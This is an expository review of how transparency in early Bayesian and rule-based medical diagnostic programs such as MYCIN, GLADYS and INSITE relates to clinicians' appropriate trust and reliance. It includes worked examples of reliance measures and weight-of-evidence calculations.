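# Transparency and clinician trust in Bayesian and rule-based diagnostic systems

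## What appropriate trust means and how it can be measured

A diagnostic decision support system is a computer program that takes facts about a patient, such as symptoms, examination findings and test results, and returns a diagnosis, a probability of disease or a treatment recommendation. Medical researchers began building these programs around 1960. From the 1970s on, many of them wanted doctors to see the program's reasoning as well as its answer. The program would sometimes be wrong, and doctors, who made the final decision, had little basis for accepting or rejecting an answer without seeing the reasoning behind it.

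Designers hoped that showing a program's reasoning would increase acceptance and help doctors catch errors. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, expected experts and non-experts to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. A doctor who could follow the reasoning might also notice where it went wrong. However, showing the reasoning can increase acceptance without making doctors better at catching mistakes. Measuring each effect requires definitions of trust and reliance, and some arithmetic.

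### Four kinds of inspectable system

An inspectable system lets a user read and check its reasoning, or the inputs and weights behind a given output. The oldest kind is the Bayesian diagnostic system, which uses Bayes' theorem to compute the probability of each disease. It starts from how common each disease is among comparable patients and adjusts that figure for every finding, according to how often the finding occurs in each disease. The best-known example is the program that a group in Leeds wrote for acute abdominal pain. Builders called such programs transparent because the inputs were frequencies that a doctor could look up and dispute. The output also had a fixed meaning. If the program gives each patient in a group an 80% probability of appendicitis, about 80 in 100 of them should have it.

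A rule-based system reaches its conclusions by chaining if-then rules that programmers write with experts. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised on antibiotics for serious infections, became the model for later systems. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, its designers wanted a simple, uniform format that was easy to modify, and they thought users would want reasonable explanations as well as good advice. Its claim to transparency was that a doctor could read the rules as sentences and the program could list the ones it had applied. Some builders of expert systems doubted that statistical programs were usefully transparent, because a doctor learns little from retracing the algebra of Bayes' theorem.

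A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, is a graph in which each node stands for a disease, a finding or an intermediate state of the body, and each arrow marks a probabilistic dependency. The simple Bayesian calculators assume that, given the disease, one finding carries no information about another. A network can drop that assumption where experts know it is false, such as when two symptoms share a cause. When the doctor enters a finding, the program recomputes the probabilities across the graph. Builders could point to the graph as a readable statement of the experts' beliefs, and to the probabilities as consequences of those beliefs.

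The risk score is simpler than any of these. It assigns points to a handful of findings, and the doctor adds them up and looks up the patient's risk in a table. The Wells score for a blood clot in the lung, for example, gives one and a half points for a heart rate above 100 and three for signs of a clot in the leg. Statisticians usually derive the points from patient records and round them. A doctor can redo the calculation on paper, but the sum doesn't show why a fast heart rate should count half as much as signs of a leg clot.

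### What "transparent" can mean

These claims rest on at least three properties. The first is a readable structure, which means a person can inspect the model's rules, tables or graph before using it on a patient. The second is output in the form of a probability, which shows the doctor how strongly the evidence supports a diagnosis. The third is an explanation of the individual case, which lists the patient's findings that counted for and against the diagnosis.

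A system can have one of these properties without the others. A neural network can output a probability of 87% without having a structure that anyone can read. An expert could check a belief network with hundreds of nodes over some weeks, while the doctor on the ward sees only a ranked list of diseases. Programmers can also add explanations of individual cases to a model whose inner workings remain obscure, but these explanations are approximations and may be wrong.

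The three properties help against different errors. A doctor who reads the structure can catch a bad rule or an outdated frequency. A case explanation can reveal a wrongly entered finding or a recent operation that was left out. An accurate probability helps the doctor decide which advice to check more carefully, since advice at 55% is more likely to be wrong than advice at 95%. An experiment on one property therefore does not establish the effects of the others.

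### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for how people respond to automated advice comes from studies of pilots and plant operators. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that false alarms multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. If 10 patients in 1,000 have a disease, an alarm that detects nine of them and also goes off for a tenth of the healthy patients produces 99 false alarms and nine true ones. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, noted that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

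Disuse, in the narrow sense, means not consulting an available system. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and over-reliance means following incorrect advice. The difference between disuse and under-reliance matters to hospitals because the remedies differ.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. In the psychological model that Lee and See borrow, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own ability all affect whether trust leads to reliance. A surgeon may think highly of a program but never use it because entering the data takes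 ten minutes, while a tired junior doctor may doubt it but follow it anyway because no senior colleague is available.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do, and they use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a program is right four times in five and a doctor expects it to be, the doctor's trust is calibrated. The same trust has poor resolution if the doctor relies on the program equally for appendicitis, where it is nearly always right, and pancreatitis, where it is often wrong. Their guidance to designers begins with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust" and includes revealing intermediate results in a form that operators can understand.

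Questionnaires measure how much people trust a system, but measuring how they rely on it requires a record of their decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that recorded decisions and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. It also found that researchers had not settled on common measures of appropriate reliance. The review gives only indirect evidence about doctors, because 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices.

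### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Each decision falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the advice was right and whether the clinician followed it.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

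When there are only two options, such as operating or waiting, a doctor who rejects wrong advice necessarily chooses the right option. When there are a dozen possible diagnoses, the doctor can reject a wrong one and choose another wrong one, so a study has to record the final diagnosis as well as whether the doctor accepted the advice.

The table leaves out what the doctor thought beforehand. If a doctor would have diagnosed appendicitis anyway and the program also gives appendicitis, their agreement does not show that the doctor relied on the program. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) deals with this by counting only cases in which the person's first judgement conflicts with the advice and exactly one of them is correct. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses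 the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The method requires participants to commit to an answer before they see the advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) objects that many real decisions include no such step, and that committing to an answer may make people reluctant to change it. Experiments that show the advice immediately are closer to much of practice, but they do not separate reliance from agreement.

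### Why better accuracy does not prove better judgement

Suppose a doctor and a system disagree about 100 patients on a yes-or-no question, so that one of them is right each time. The number of correct final decisions depends on how often the system is right, how often the doctor follows it when it is right, and how often the doctor follows it when it is wrong. The last column below gives this number, which is the cases where the doctor followed right advice plus the cases where the doctor rejected wrong advice.

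| System is right in | Doctor follows right advice | Doctor follows wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cases | 60% | 60% | 42 + 12 = 54 |
| 70 cases | 80% | 80% | 56 + 6 = 62 |
| 70 cases | 80% | 40% | 56 + 18 = 74 |
| 30 cases | 60% | 60% | 18 + 28 = 46 |
| 30 cases | 80% | 80% | 24 + 14 = 38 |

Between the top two rows, the doctor gains eight correct decisions without being able to tell right advice from wrong. Following advice at random 80% of the time would do as well. Following all of it would do better, with 70 correct, but the doctor's review would then add nothing. When the system is right in 70 cases, the doctor outperforms it only in the row with 74, because the two rates differ there. In the bottom rows, the same increase in blind following reduces the number of correct decisions by eight.

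Let *p* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *h* the rate at which the doctor follows right advice and *f* the rate at which the doctor follows wrong advice. The share of correct decisions is *ph* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). If the doctor follows advice at the same rate *r* whether it is right or wrong, this reduces to (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*r*. Accuracy then rises with *r* when *p* is above one half and falls when *p* is below one half. Schoeffer and colleagues prove this for systems that are right more than half the time, counting all cases and not only disagreements.

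A good system can be right in only 30 of 100 disagreements with a doctor. If the doctor is right 90% of the time, the program is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 26 of every 100 patients, and the program will be right on eight of those, or 31%. An experienced specialist with a decent program may well be in this position, so a display that improves a novice's results by making the program more persuasive could worsen the specialist's.

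Equal gains in accuracy can also come from opposite changes in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow a random half of the advice from a system that is 70% accurate, and so get half their decisions right. With one new display, they follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct, and their accuracy rises to 60%. With another, they follow 90% of the advice and reject only correct advice. Their accuracy also rises to 60%, but they no longer correct any of the system's mistakes.

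To separate such cases, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a measure of reliance quality, *Q*. It places the observed accuracy on a scale from 0, the worst result possible for someone who follows advice that often, to 1, the best. A person who follows 70% of the advice from a 70%-accurate system can be correct between 40% and 100% of the time. Choosing at random which advice to follow gives 58% on average, a *Q* of 0.3. However, *Q* varies with how often people follow advice, even when they choose at random. Someone who follows half the advice at random gets 0.5, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 may reflect only a greater readiness to follow.

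*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure from signal detection theory that does not have this defect. Discrimination, *d*′, is *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a rate into a distance from the mean of a normal distribution. Bias, *c*, is −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)], which is negative for people who tend to accept advice. Both blind doctors in the table have a *d*′ of zero, but *c* is −0.25 for the one who follows 60% of advice and −0.84 for the one who follows 80%. The doctor who follows 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has a *d*′ of about 1.1.

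Berger and colleagues applied this analysis to ten existing datasets, four of them medical, with more than 41,000 human decisions. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in roughly 62% of the disagreements, so at these rates people's final answers were correct in about 52 of every 100 disagreements, compared with 62 if they had always accepted the AI's answer. People could tell good advice from bad to some degree, but they lost more correct answers by rejecting too much advice than they gained from this ability. When the AI explained its answer, neither discrimination nor bias changed in a consistent direction.

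### Judging a decision by its outcome

Guo and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the four cells. The usual definition classifies each decision by its outcome, which the person deciding could not know. Suppose a doctor has good grounds to think that the program is 90% likely to be right about a patient and that her own opinion is much less likely to be right. She ought to follow the program, yet one time in ten her decision will fall in the over-reliance cell.

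One way to measure appropriate trust is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first judgement and the AI's recommendation, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than this ideal decision-maker would. The person's shortfall from the ideal consists of reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Using payoffs also lets an analyst count a missed appendicitis as worse than an unnecessary operation, a difference that plain accuracy doesn't capture.

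In this model, an explanation does not help the ideal agent, because it only reworks information already in the case and the recommendation. Any benefit must come from helping an imperfect doctor use that information. However, the model assumes that the agent knows how often the AI and the human err in each kind of case, which a doctor with a new program does not know.

The objection is strong against blaming a doctor for one decision, but weaker against comparing rates over many patients. The comparison tests whether visible reasoning widens the gap between how often doctors follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. It does not require them to follow all correct advice and reject all incorrect advice. The two rates can be calculated from the advice, the doctor's decision and the correct answer, whereas the ideal benchmark also requires an estimate of how much the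 doctor could have inferred from the available information, which few hospital records can supply.

### What a study has to report

A recent experiment shows why it is useful to measure the rates separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, a written explanation, or both. Participants' accuracy was 61.8% with the overall advice alone and 66.9% with both additions, which suggests that transparency helped.

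Participants followed right advice more often with the full display than with the bare advice (77.4% versus 67.8%), but they rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%). The differences in rejection across the four groups were within the range of chance, so the experiment does not establish that the full display made people worse at catching errors. It also gives no sign that the display made them better. If the AI had been right in only 30% of cases and these rates had held, accuracy would have been about 48% with the full display and 51% with the bare advice. The rates might have changed, though, since people adjust to the quality of the advice they get.

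An overall average can hide a loss of accuracy in medical data too. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found that explanations raised medical students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the overall average would show a gain of about three points.

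A test of whether visible reasoning improves doctors' judgement must include some wrong advice, and must report how often doctors followed the right advice separately from how often they followed the wrong advice. It also needs a comparison group that gets the same advice without the reasoning. Reliance has become more appropriate if doctors follow more of the right advice without following more of the wrong advice, or reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. If both rates rise, the doctors have become more compliant, and whether patients benefit depends on how accurate the system is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

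Such a test needs a fair number of system errors. If a system is right 90% of the time, 200 decisions include only 20 pieces of wrong advice. If doctors reject 40% of those, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. Researchers can add errors in a laboratory study, but this may make doctors warier than they would be on a ward. A hospital study should also count patients for whom nobody opened the program, because a study limited to cases where doctors used it would miss disuse.

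## What the early systems let a doctor inspect

Early diagnostic programs differed widely in what they showed doctors of their reasoning. MYCIN printed the rules it was using, and the Leeds program for abdominal pain printed a list of probabilities. GLADYS, a program from Glasgow, listed the findings for and against a diagnosis. INSITE, developed at Stanford in the early 1990s, traced how the findings had changed the result of a belief network. Each display can expose some mistakes, but some mistakes don't show up in any of them.

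### MYCIN

During a consultation, MYCIN displayed numbered questions about the patient and the laboratory cultures, and the doctor typed the answers. Programmers built its rules from 60 standard components, which let the program translate any rule into English. Rule 9, for example, concludes that a bacterium is *Neisseria* if it is round and gram-negative (it loses the dye in a standard staining test).

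Rule 9 has a certainty factor of 0.8. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a scale for these factors from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). The number in a rule expresses how strongly the conclusion follows if the conditions hold. It isn't a frequency, so a doctor could not check it by counting patients. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez) reports that researchers later showed MYCIN's model of certainty factors to be inconsistent and capable of producing wrong results.

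MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining, starting from a goal and looking for rules that could reach it. To identify a bacterium, it took the rules that draw conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. A condition it could not yet evaluate became a new goal, with rules of its own. If no rule could settle that goal, the program displayed a question for the doctor, so every question came from a rule with a condition to check.

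The WHY command displayed the rule that had prompted a question. Scott and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which question 15 asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program prints its current goal, which is to find the bacterium's category, and then rule 37. It separates the conditions it has already established (the bacterium is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) from the one it still has to check. If the patient caught the infection outside hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, and weak evidence (0.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up one level and prints rule 3, which uses the category to identify the bacterium.

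With the HOW command, a doctor could go in the other direction, from a conclusion to its grounds. In the same consultation, the doctor asks how the program established that the bacterium can grow with or without oxygen. The program cites rule 27, which supported this conclusion at 0.8 and the alternative, that it grows only without oxygen, at 0.2. When the doctor asks about the gram stain, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question. A doctor who had typed the wrong answer could find the mistake this way.

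MYCIN could answer these questions because it recorded each goal, the rules it had tried and the condition that made any rule fail. After the consultation, the doctor could also ask in simple English why MYCIN had not reached some other conclusion. The program then looked for the rules that would have led to that conclusion and reported what had blocked them.

The facility grew out of a debugging command. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe, the original program's author, added a command called RULE to display the current rule in LISP code. At the weekly research meetings, the group realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY, built the record of goals and added a second command, HOW. A 1973 paper by Anthony Gorry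 of MIT had also persuaded the group that a program should show the steps and facts used in its deductions, so that experts could correct them.

This origin helps explain why the display didn't justify the rules. WHY and HOW worked well for a programmer looking for a fault, who needs to know which rule is running, but a doctor may also want to know why they should believe it. William Clancey discovered this gap when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach students, and found that the explanation facility did little for them. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later wrote that it would have been more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

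In his 1983 article, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey argued that builders should make the structural, strategic and support knowledge behind the rules explicit. Support knowledge is the medical justification for a rule. Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of a rule for choosing a combination of two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside. The rule omits the reason, which is that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Strategic knowledge covers the order of the work, such as why to consider one group of diseases before another. Structural knowledge covers how diseases and findings relate to one another. A programmer might put a condition on the patient's age before a condition on alcoholism, so that the program never asks whether a small child drinks. The printed rule lists both conditions in the same way, so a reader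 may conclude that age is medical evidence.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* accepts the objection and describes the lack of support knowledge as most serious in teaching, where the program cannot assume that users already know the rules and only need a reminder. The problem also affects doctors who consult the program for advice. A specialist in infections can supply the missing pharmacology from memory but has the least need for advice on antibiotics. The doctors most likely to consult such a program are less able to judge whether a rule is sound.

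Wallis and Shortliffe note that the overall reasoning was also hard to follow, because a user had to display every rule involved. Users could add a number to the WHY command to get a summary of several rules, but they seldom did. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that adjusted its explanations to the user. A person who rated their expertise at 3 out of 10 and asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones got a two-step explanation that the gland raises calcium in the blood and this leads to stones. A request for more detail produced four steps, including the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine.

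MYCIN never entered routine care, so no record exists of doctors using WHY and HOW on a busy ward. Its explanation features survived in EMYCIN, a toolkit for building other rule-based systems.

### The Leeds program

The Leeds program required less of the doctor. The surgeon filled in a printed form with the patient's history and examination results, and later read a printout in English. The designers wanted doctors to be able to use it without any knowledge of computing, and compared it to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor is free to disregard. In a commentary on the group's work, Hasman notes that they deliberately chose acute abdominal pain because it is common, it has few usual causes, and an operation often reveals the correct diagnosis soon afterwards.

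The program considered seven possibilities: appendicitis, inflammation of the gallbladder, obstruction of the small bowel, pancreatitis, a perforated ulcer, diverticular disease and "non-specific" pain that settles without a known cause. For each disease *D* and findings *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, it computed

P(*D*) × P(*f*₁ | *D*) × P(*f*₂ | *D*) × … × P(*f*ₙ | *D*).

P(*D*) is the share of patients who have the disease, and P(*f*₁ | *D*) is the share of patients with that disease who show the first finding. Dividing each of the seven products by their total gives probabilities that add up to 100%.

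Multiplying this way is correct only if the findings are independent given the disease. Gammerman and Thatcher (1991), in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, call the method "Simple Bayes" and report that most computer diagnosis of the time used it.

A list of probabilities shows a surgeon how likely appendicitis is according to the program and which diagnoses rank next, but not which findings produced the figures. A surgeon who expected 30% and reads 85% cannot tell from the list whether the program gave great weight to one symptom, someone misread the form, or the surgeon underestimated the evidence. Surgeons could inspect the frequencies used to calculate the figure, but they would have had to look up each one and repeat the multiplication.

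### GLADYS and the weight of evidence

Suermondt and Cooper, in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, report that builders of rule-based systems commonly claimed that probabilistic reasoning was difficult, if not impossible, to explain. They cite Davis and Clancey, who had both worked on MYCIN's explanations. Lacave and Díez partly agree with this claim. They consider probabilistic methods more accurate and robust than methods that imitate an expert's reasoning, but more foreign to people.

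GLADYS, the Glasgow Dyspepsia System, was an early decision aid for dyspepsia. *Evaluation of a statistical diagnostic system (GLADYS)* (Knill-Jones, Crean and colleagues, 1988) uses that term broadly for stomach and bowel symptoms that are not acute. Some of the same researchers had already shown in *Computer interrogation of patients* (Lucas, Card and colleagues, 1976) that a computer could interview patients directly, using a screen, a special keyboard and questions that adapted to each patient. David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones published an account of GLADYS in 1984. The system explained its conclusion with a table that showed the user which findings contributed to it and which conflicted with it.

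Such a table is possible because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it. The logarithm of this ratio is called the weight of evidence, which is positive when the finding supports the disease and negative when it counts against it. *Induction and Uncertainty Management Techniques Applied to Veterinary Medical Diagnosis* traces this measure to Alan Turing and names GLADYS as its most notable user.

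Suppose a quarter of the patients at a clinic have a duodenal ulcer, an ulcer just below the stomach. The odds that a new patient has one are then one to three, or about 0.33. This patient has pain that wakes them at night, sleeps poorly, and feels worse after meals. The likelihood ratios for these three findings, invented for this example, are 4, 2 and 0.5. The calculation multiplies the odds by each ratio or, equivalently, adds the logarithm of each ratio, its weight, to the logarithm of the odds.

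| | Odds or likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Pain at night | 4 | +1.39 |
| Poor sleep | 2 | +0.69 |
| Worse after meals | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Final odds | 1.33 | +0.29 |

Odds of 1.33 correspond to a probability of 1.33 ÷ 2.33, or about 0.57. A doctor can see that pain at night is the strongest evidence for an ulcer, and that the effects of meals and poor sleep cancel out. If the patient never mentioned pain at night, the doctor can remove that row, and the probability returns to 0.25. In this respect the table is easier to use than a chain of rules, because every finding appears on the same scale.

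### When one finding repeats another

Poor sleep may add nothing once the doctor knows whether the patient has pain at night. Suppose that 80% of patients with an ulcer and 20% of other patients have pain at night, which gives the ratio of 4. Suppose also that 70% of people with pain at night and 20% of people without it sleep poorly, whether or not they have an ulcer. Poor sleep then occurs in 60% of patients with an ulcer and 30% of other patients, so its likelihood ratio is 2, as in the table.

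Among patients with pain at night, however, poor sleep is equally common in those with and without an ulcer. Once the doctor knows about the pain, the correct ratio for poor sleep is 1 and its weight is 0. The correct odds are 0.33 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.67, which gives a probability of 0.40. The program also multiplied by 2 for poor sleep, so it counted part of the evidence twice.

*The Compilation of Decision Models* expresses a decision as a threshold, the total weight of evidence needed before acting. It also makes explicit that weights can be added only if the findings are independent, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. If the doctor investigates further whenever an ulcer is more likely than not, the findings must contribute a total weight of at least 1.10 to overcome the starting odds. The table's total of 1.39 would lead the doctor to investigate, but the correct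 total of 0.69 would not.

A doctor couldn't find the mistake from the table alone. All three likelihood ratios match the clinic's records, and the column adds up. The mistake is adding them at all, and detecting it requires knowing how often patients have both symptoms together, which the table doesn't show. A doctor might suspect from medical knowledge that pain at night and poor sleep overlap, but overlap is much harder to notice among 20 findings, or between two laboratory tests that respond to the same process.

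Statisticians can reduce the problem by estimating all the weights together from patient records, which lowers the weights of related findings to account for the overlap. The display otherwise looks the same, so a reader still has to trust that the statisticians made the adjustment properly.

### INSITE

A belief network can represent the overlap directly. Its builders draw an arrow from pain at night to poor sleep and enter the probability of poor sleep with and without the pain. When the doctor enters all three findings from the example, the program computes 0.40. However, the findings no longer have fixed weights that anyone can add up, because the effect of one finding depends on which others are present.

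Henri Suermondt and Gregory Cooper developed INSITE, a program that explained the results of Bayesian networks. They tested it on ALARM, a 37-node network for anaesthetists that described the heart and lungs. ALARM took readings that anaesthetists routinely monitor during surgery and returned the probabilities of several emergencies. INSITE then added a graphical display and short passages of text, which it assembled from prepared fragments.

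INSITE measured the influence of a finding by removing it, running the network again and comparing the results. The measure is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the possible values of the diagnosis, where *p* is the probability of each value with all the findings and *q* is its probability with one removed. It is zero when the removal changes nothing. For the ulcer example, in a network that wrongly treats the three symptoms as independent, the procedure gives these results.

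| Finding removed | Probability of ulcer without it | Size of change | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain at night | 0.25 | 0.23 | Supports |
| Poor sleep | 0.40 | 0.06 | Supports |
| Worse after meals | 0.73 | 0.06 | Conflicts |

The last column comes from what INSITE's designers called conflict analysis. Together, the findings raised the probability from 0.25 to 0.57. A finding therefore supports the result if removing it alone lowers the probability, and conflicts with the result if removing it raises the probability. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* that this method works only when the diagnosis has two possible values. With more values, one finding can support the overall change for some values and conflict with it for others.

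In the network with the arrow, removing poor sleep leaves the probability at 0.40, so INSITE would correctly show that poor sleep has no influence. In the network without the arrow, INSITE would show that poor sleep raised the probability from 0.40 to 0.57. Each explanation accurately describes the network that produced it. An accurate account of a program's reasoning can therefore misstate the evidence about the patient, and the doctor would have to notice the missing arrow to detect the error.

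A finding's apparent importance also depends on how the program measures it. BANTER, a later program based on INSITE, measured how far each finding on its own moved the probability from its starting value. Even in the correct network, poor sleep alone raises the probability of an ulcer from 0.25 to 0.40, so this method rates it as important, although it no longer is once the doctor knows about the pain. Kyrimi and colleagues warn that ignoring the other findings can mislead in this way. Removing findings one at a time can instead understate their importance. If two findings were exact copies, removing either one would change nothing, so both would appear unimportant. INSITE could also remove findings in groups, but nine findings already form 511 possible groups, and each additional finding roughly doubles the number.

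INSITE also looked for the chains of reasoning that connected a finding to the diagnosis. It listed the paths through the network and compared the probability of each intermediate variable before and after the doctor entered the findings. If a variable's probability had hardly changed, INSITE discarded the path, since the variable appeared to block any influence. It then tested the remaining paths by removing individual arrows. It highlighted on screen the chains that agreed with the result and shaded those that conflicted.

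INSITE required the user to specify a range within which differences in the probability did not matter. Kyrimi and colleagues thought this was too much to ask under time pressure, and designed a method that needs no input from the user. In their example, an injured patient is 8.7 times as likely as the average trauma patient to develop coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot. The explanation lists the evidence for coagulopathy, including blood in the chest, a high-energy injury and more than 500 ml of fluids, and the evidence against it, such as the absence of a pelvic fracture. A more detailed level adds that these findings affected the probability through tissue injury and tissue perfusion (the blood supply to the tissues), neither of which the doctor had observed directly.

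GLADYS and INSITE showed that probabilistic reasoning could be explained, contrary to the claim that nobody could do it. Both could show on a common scale how much each finding contributed and which findings conflicted, which MYCIN's printed rules could not. The claim is still partly right, because a table of weights, like a printed rule, doesn't give the medical mechanism behind a number. The chains in a belief network come closer when the arrows stand for causes, but they show only the causes that the builders included. In 2002, Lacave and Díez judged that most expert systems still gave even poorer explanations than MYCIN had, and that no explanation method for either kind of system satisfied its users.

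### Mistakes that the displays reveal and hide

All four displays can help a doctor notice wrong or missing facts about the patient, though the Leeds list of probabilities helps least. A surprising weight can also give the doctor a specific reason to reject the advice. For example, a program might treat a normal temperature as strong evidence against an infection when the doctor knows that the patient takes drugs that suppress fever.

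A doctor has to look at the explanation before any of this can happen. MYCIN displayed its rules when the user typed a command, and Suermondt and Cooper expected users to consult INSITE when a result surprised them. They list four causes of surprise: there may be too many findings to combine mentally, the findings may conflict, the user may not understand the chain of reasoning, or the user may disagree with the people who built the network. Only the last directly raises the possibility that the program is wrong. A wrong result that matches what the doctor already thinks causes no surprise, so the doctor has little reason to ask for an explanation.

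Designers had other aims besides catching errors. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion as reasons for explanations, and associates debugging with the system's builders. Lacave and Díez similarly write that explanations help builders find and correct wrong information during evaluation, and help convince doctors that the results are correct once the system is in use. INSITE's designers, however, wanted users to judge the knowledge in the network for themselves. In their small experiment, the doctors and students rated ALARM's model as too simple more often when they had explanations.

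Unrepresentative data are harder to detect. *A database on dyspepsia*, by Crean, Holden and colleagues, describes 1,540 patients whom the Glasgow group studied at a single referral hospital between 1974 and 1987. Duodenal ulcer was the most common main diagnosis, at 26%. Family doctors also see many patients they don't refer to hospital, and ulcers may be less common among them. If the true figure in a practice is 10%, the three findings in the original table raise the probability to 31% rather than 57%, even if the weights are correct and the symptoms are independent. A doctor can question the starting odds if the display includes them, but a list of findings for and against a diagnosis leaves them out.

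The weights may also vary from place to place, because doctors in different hospitals define and record findings differently. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, found that a Bayesian program for abdominal pain was right in only 48–59% of cases at three Scottish hospitals, far below what the Leeds group had reported for its own patients. One possible reason is that the program's data did not transfer to the Scottish hospitals. A surgeon could not have seen this difference in accuracy from the output for a single patient.

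It is equally hard for a doctor to see that a disease has been left out. A likelihood ratio compares two possibilities without showing how well either fits the findings. A set of findings that occurs in 40% of patients with appendicitis and 4% of those with non-specific pain has a ratio of 10. So does a set that occurs in 0.04% and 0.004%, although findings that rare in both groups suggest that the patient has something else. The Leeds program could only divide 100% among seven possibilities, and in a series of 304 patients, eight had conditions that were not on its list, including bleeding ovarian cysts and a perforated bowel cancer. MYCIN had a comparable limit, since it could explain why a rule had failed but not why nobody had written the rule that the case required.

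## What doctors said they wanted

MYCIN's designers thought that doctors would want explanations, but the surveys of the 1960s and 1970s could not confirm this. Most covered doctors' views on medical computing in general, and none covered what a consultation program would have to do to be acceptable. Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians that question in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981. The physicians ranked explanation first, and later researchers cited the survey as evidence that doctors would not accept a program that lacked it.

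### The Stanford survey

Of the 146 physicians, 85 had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980 and filled in the questionnaire beforehand. People who sign up for such a course may have unusual views, so Teach and Shortliffe also wrote to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated doctors in the surrounding community. Sixty-one of them (41%) replied. Almost half of all respondents had no experience with computers.

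One part of the questionnaire listed 15 demands a doctor might make of a consultation program. The doctors rated each from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| A consultation program should | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
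| Improve the cost-efficiency of tests and treatments | 0.85 |
| Learn automatically when interacting with experts | 0.84 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate doctors' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 |
| Demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Respond to spoken commands, without typing | 0.26 |
| Not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 |
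| Greatly reduce what doctors must learn and remember | −0.08 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation had the highest mean rating and the least variation of any demand. The doctors who had registered for the tutorial did not differ noticeably from the others in their demands, so enthusiasm for computers probably doesn't explain the result. But nearly all the respondents had academic ties, and Teach and Shortliffe warned in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty to doctors nationally. In their recommendations, though, they wrote that they saw no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey.

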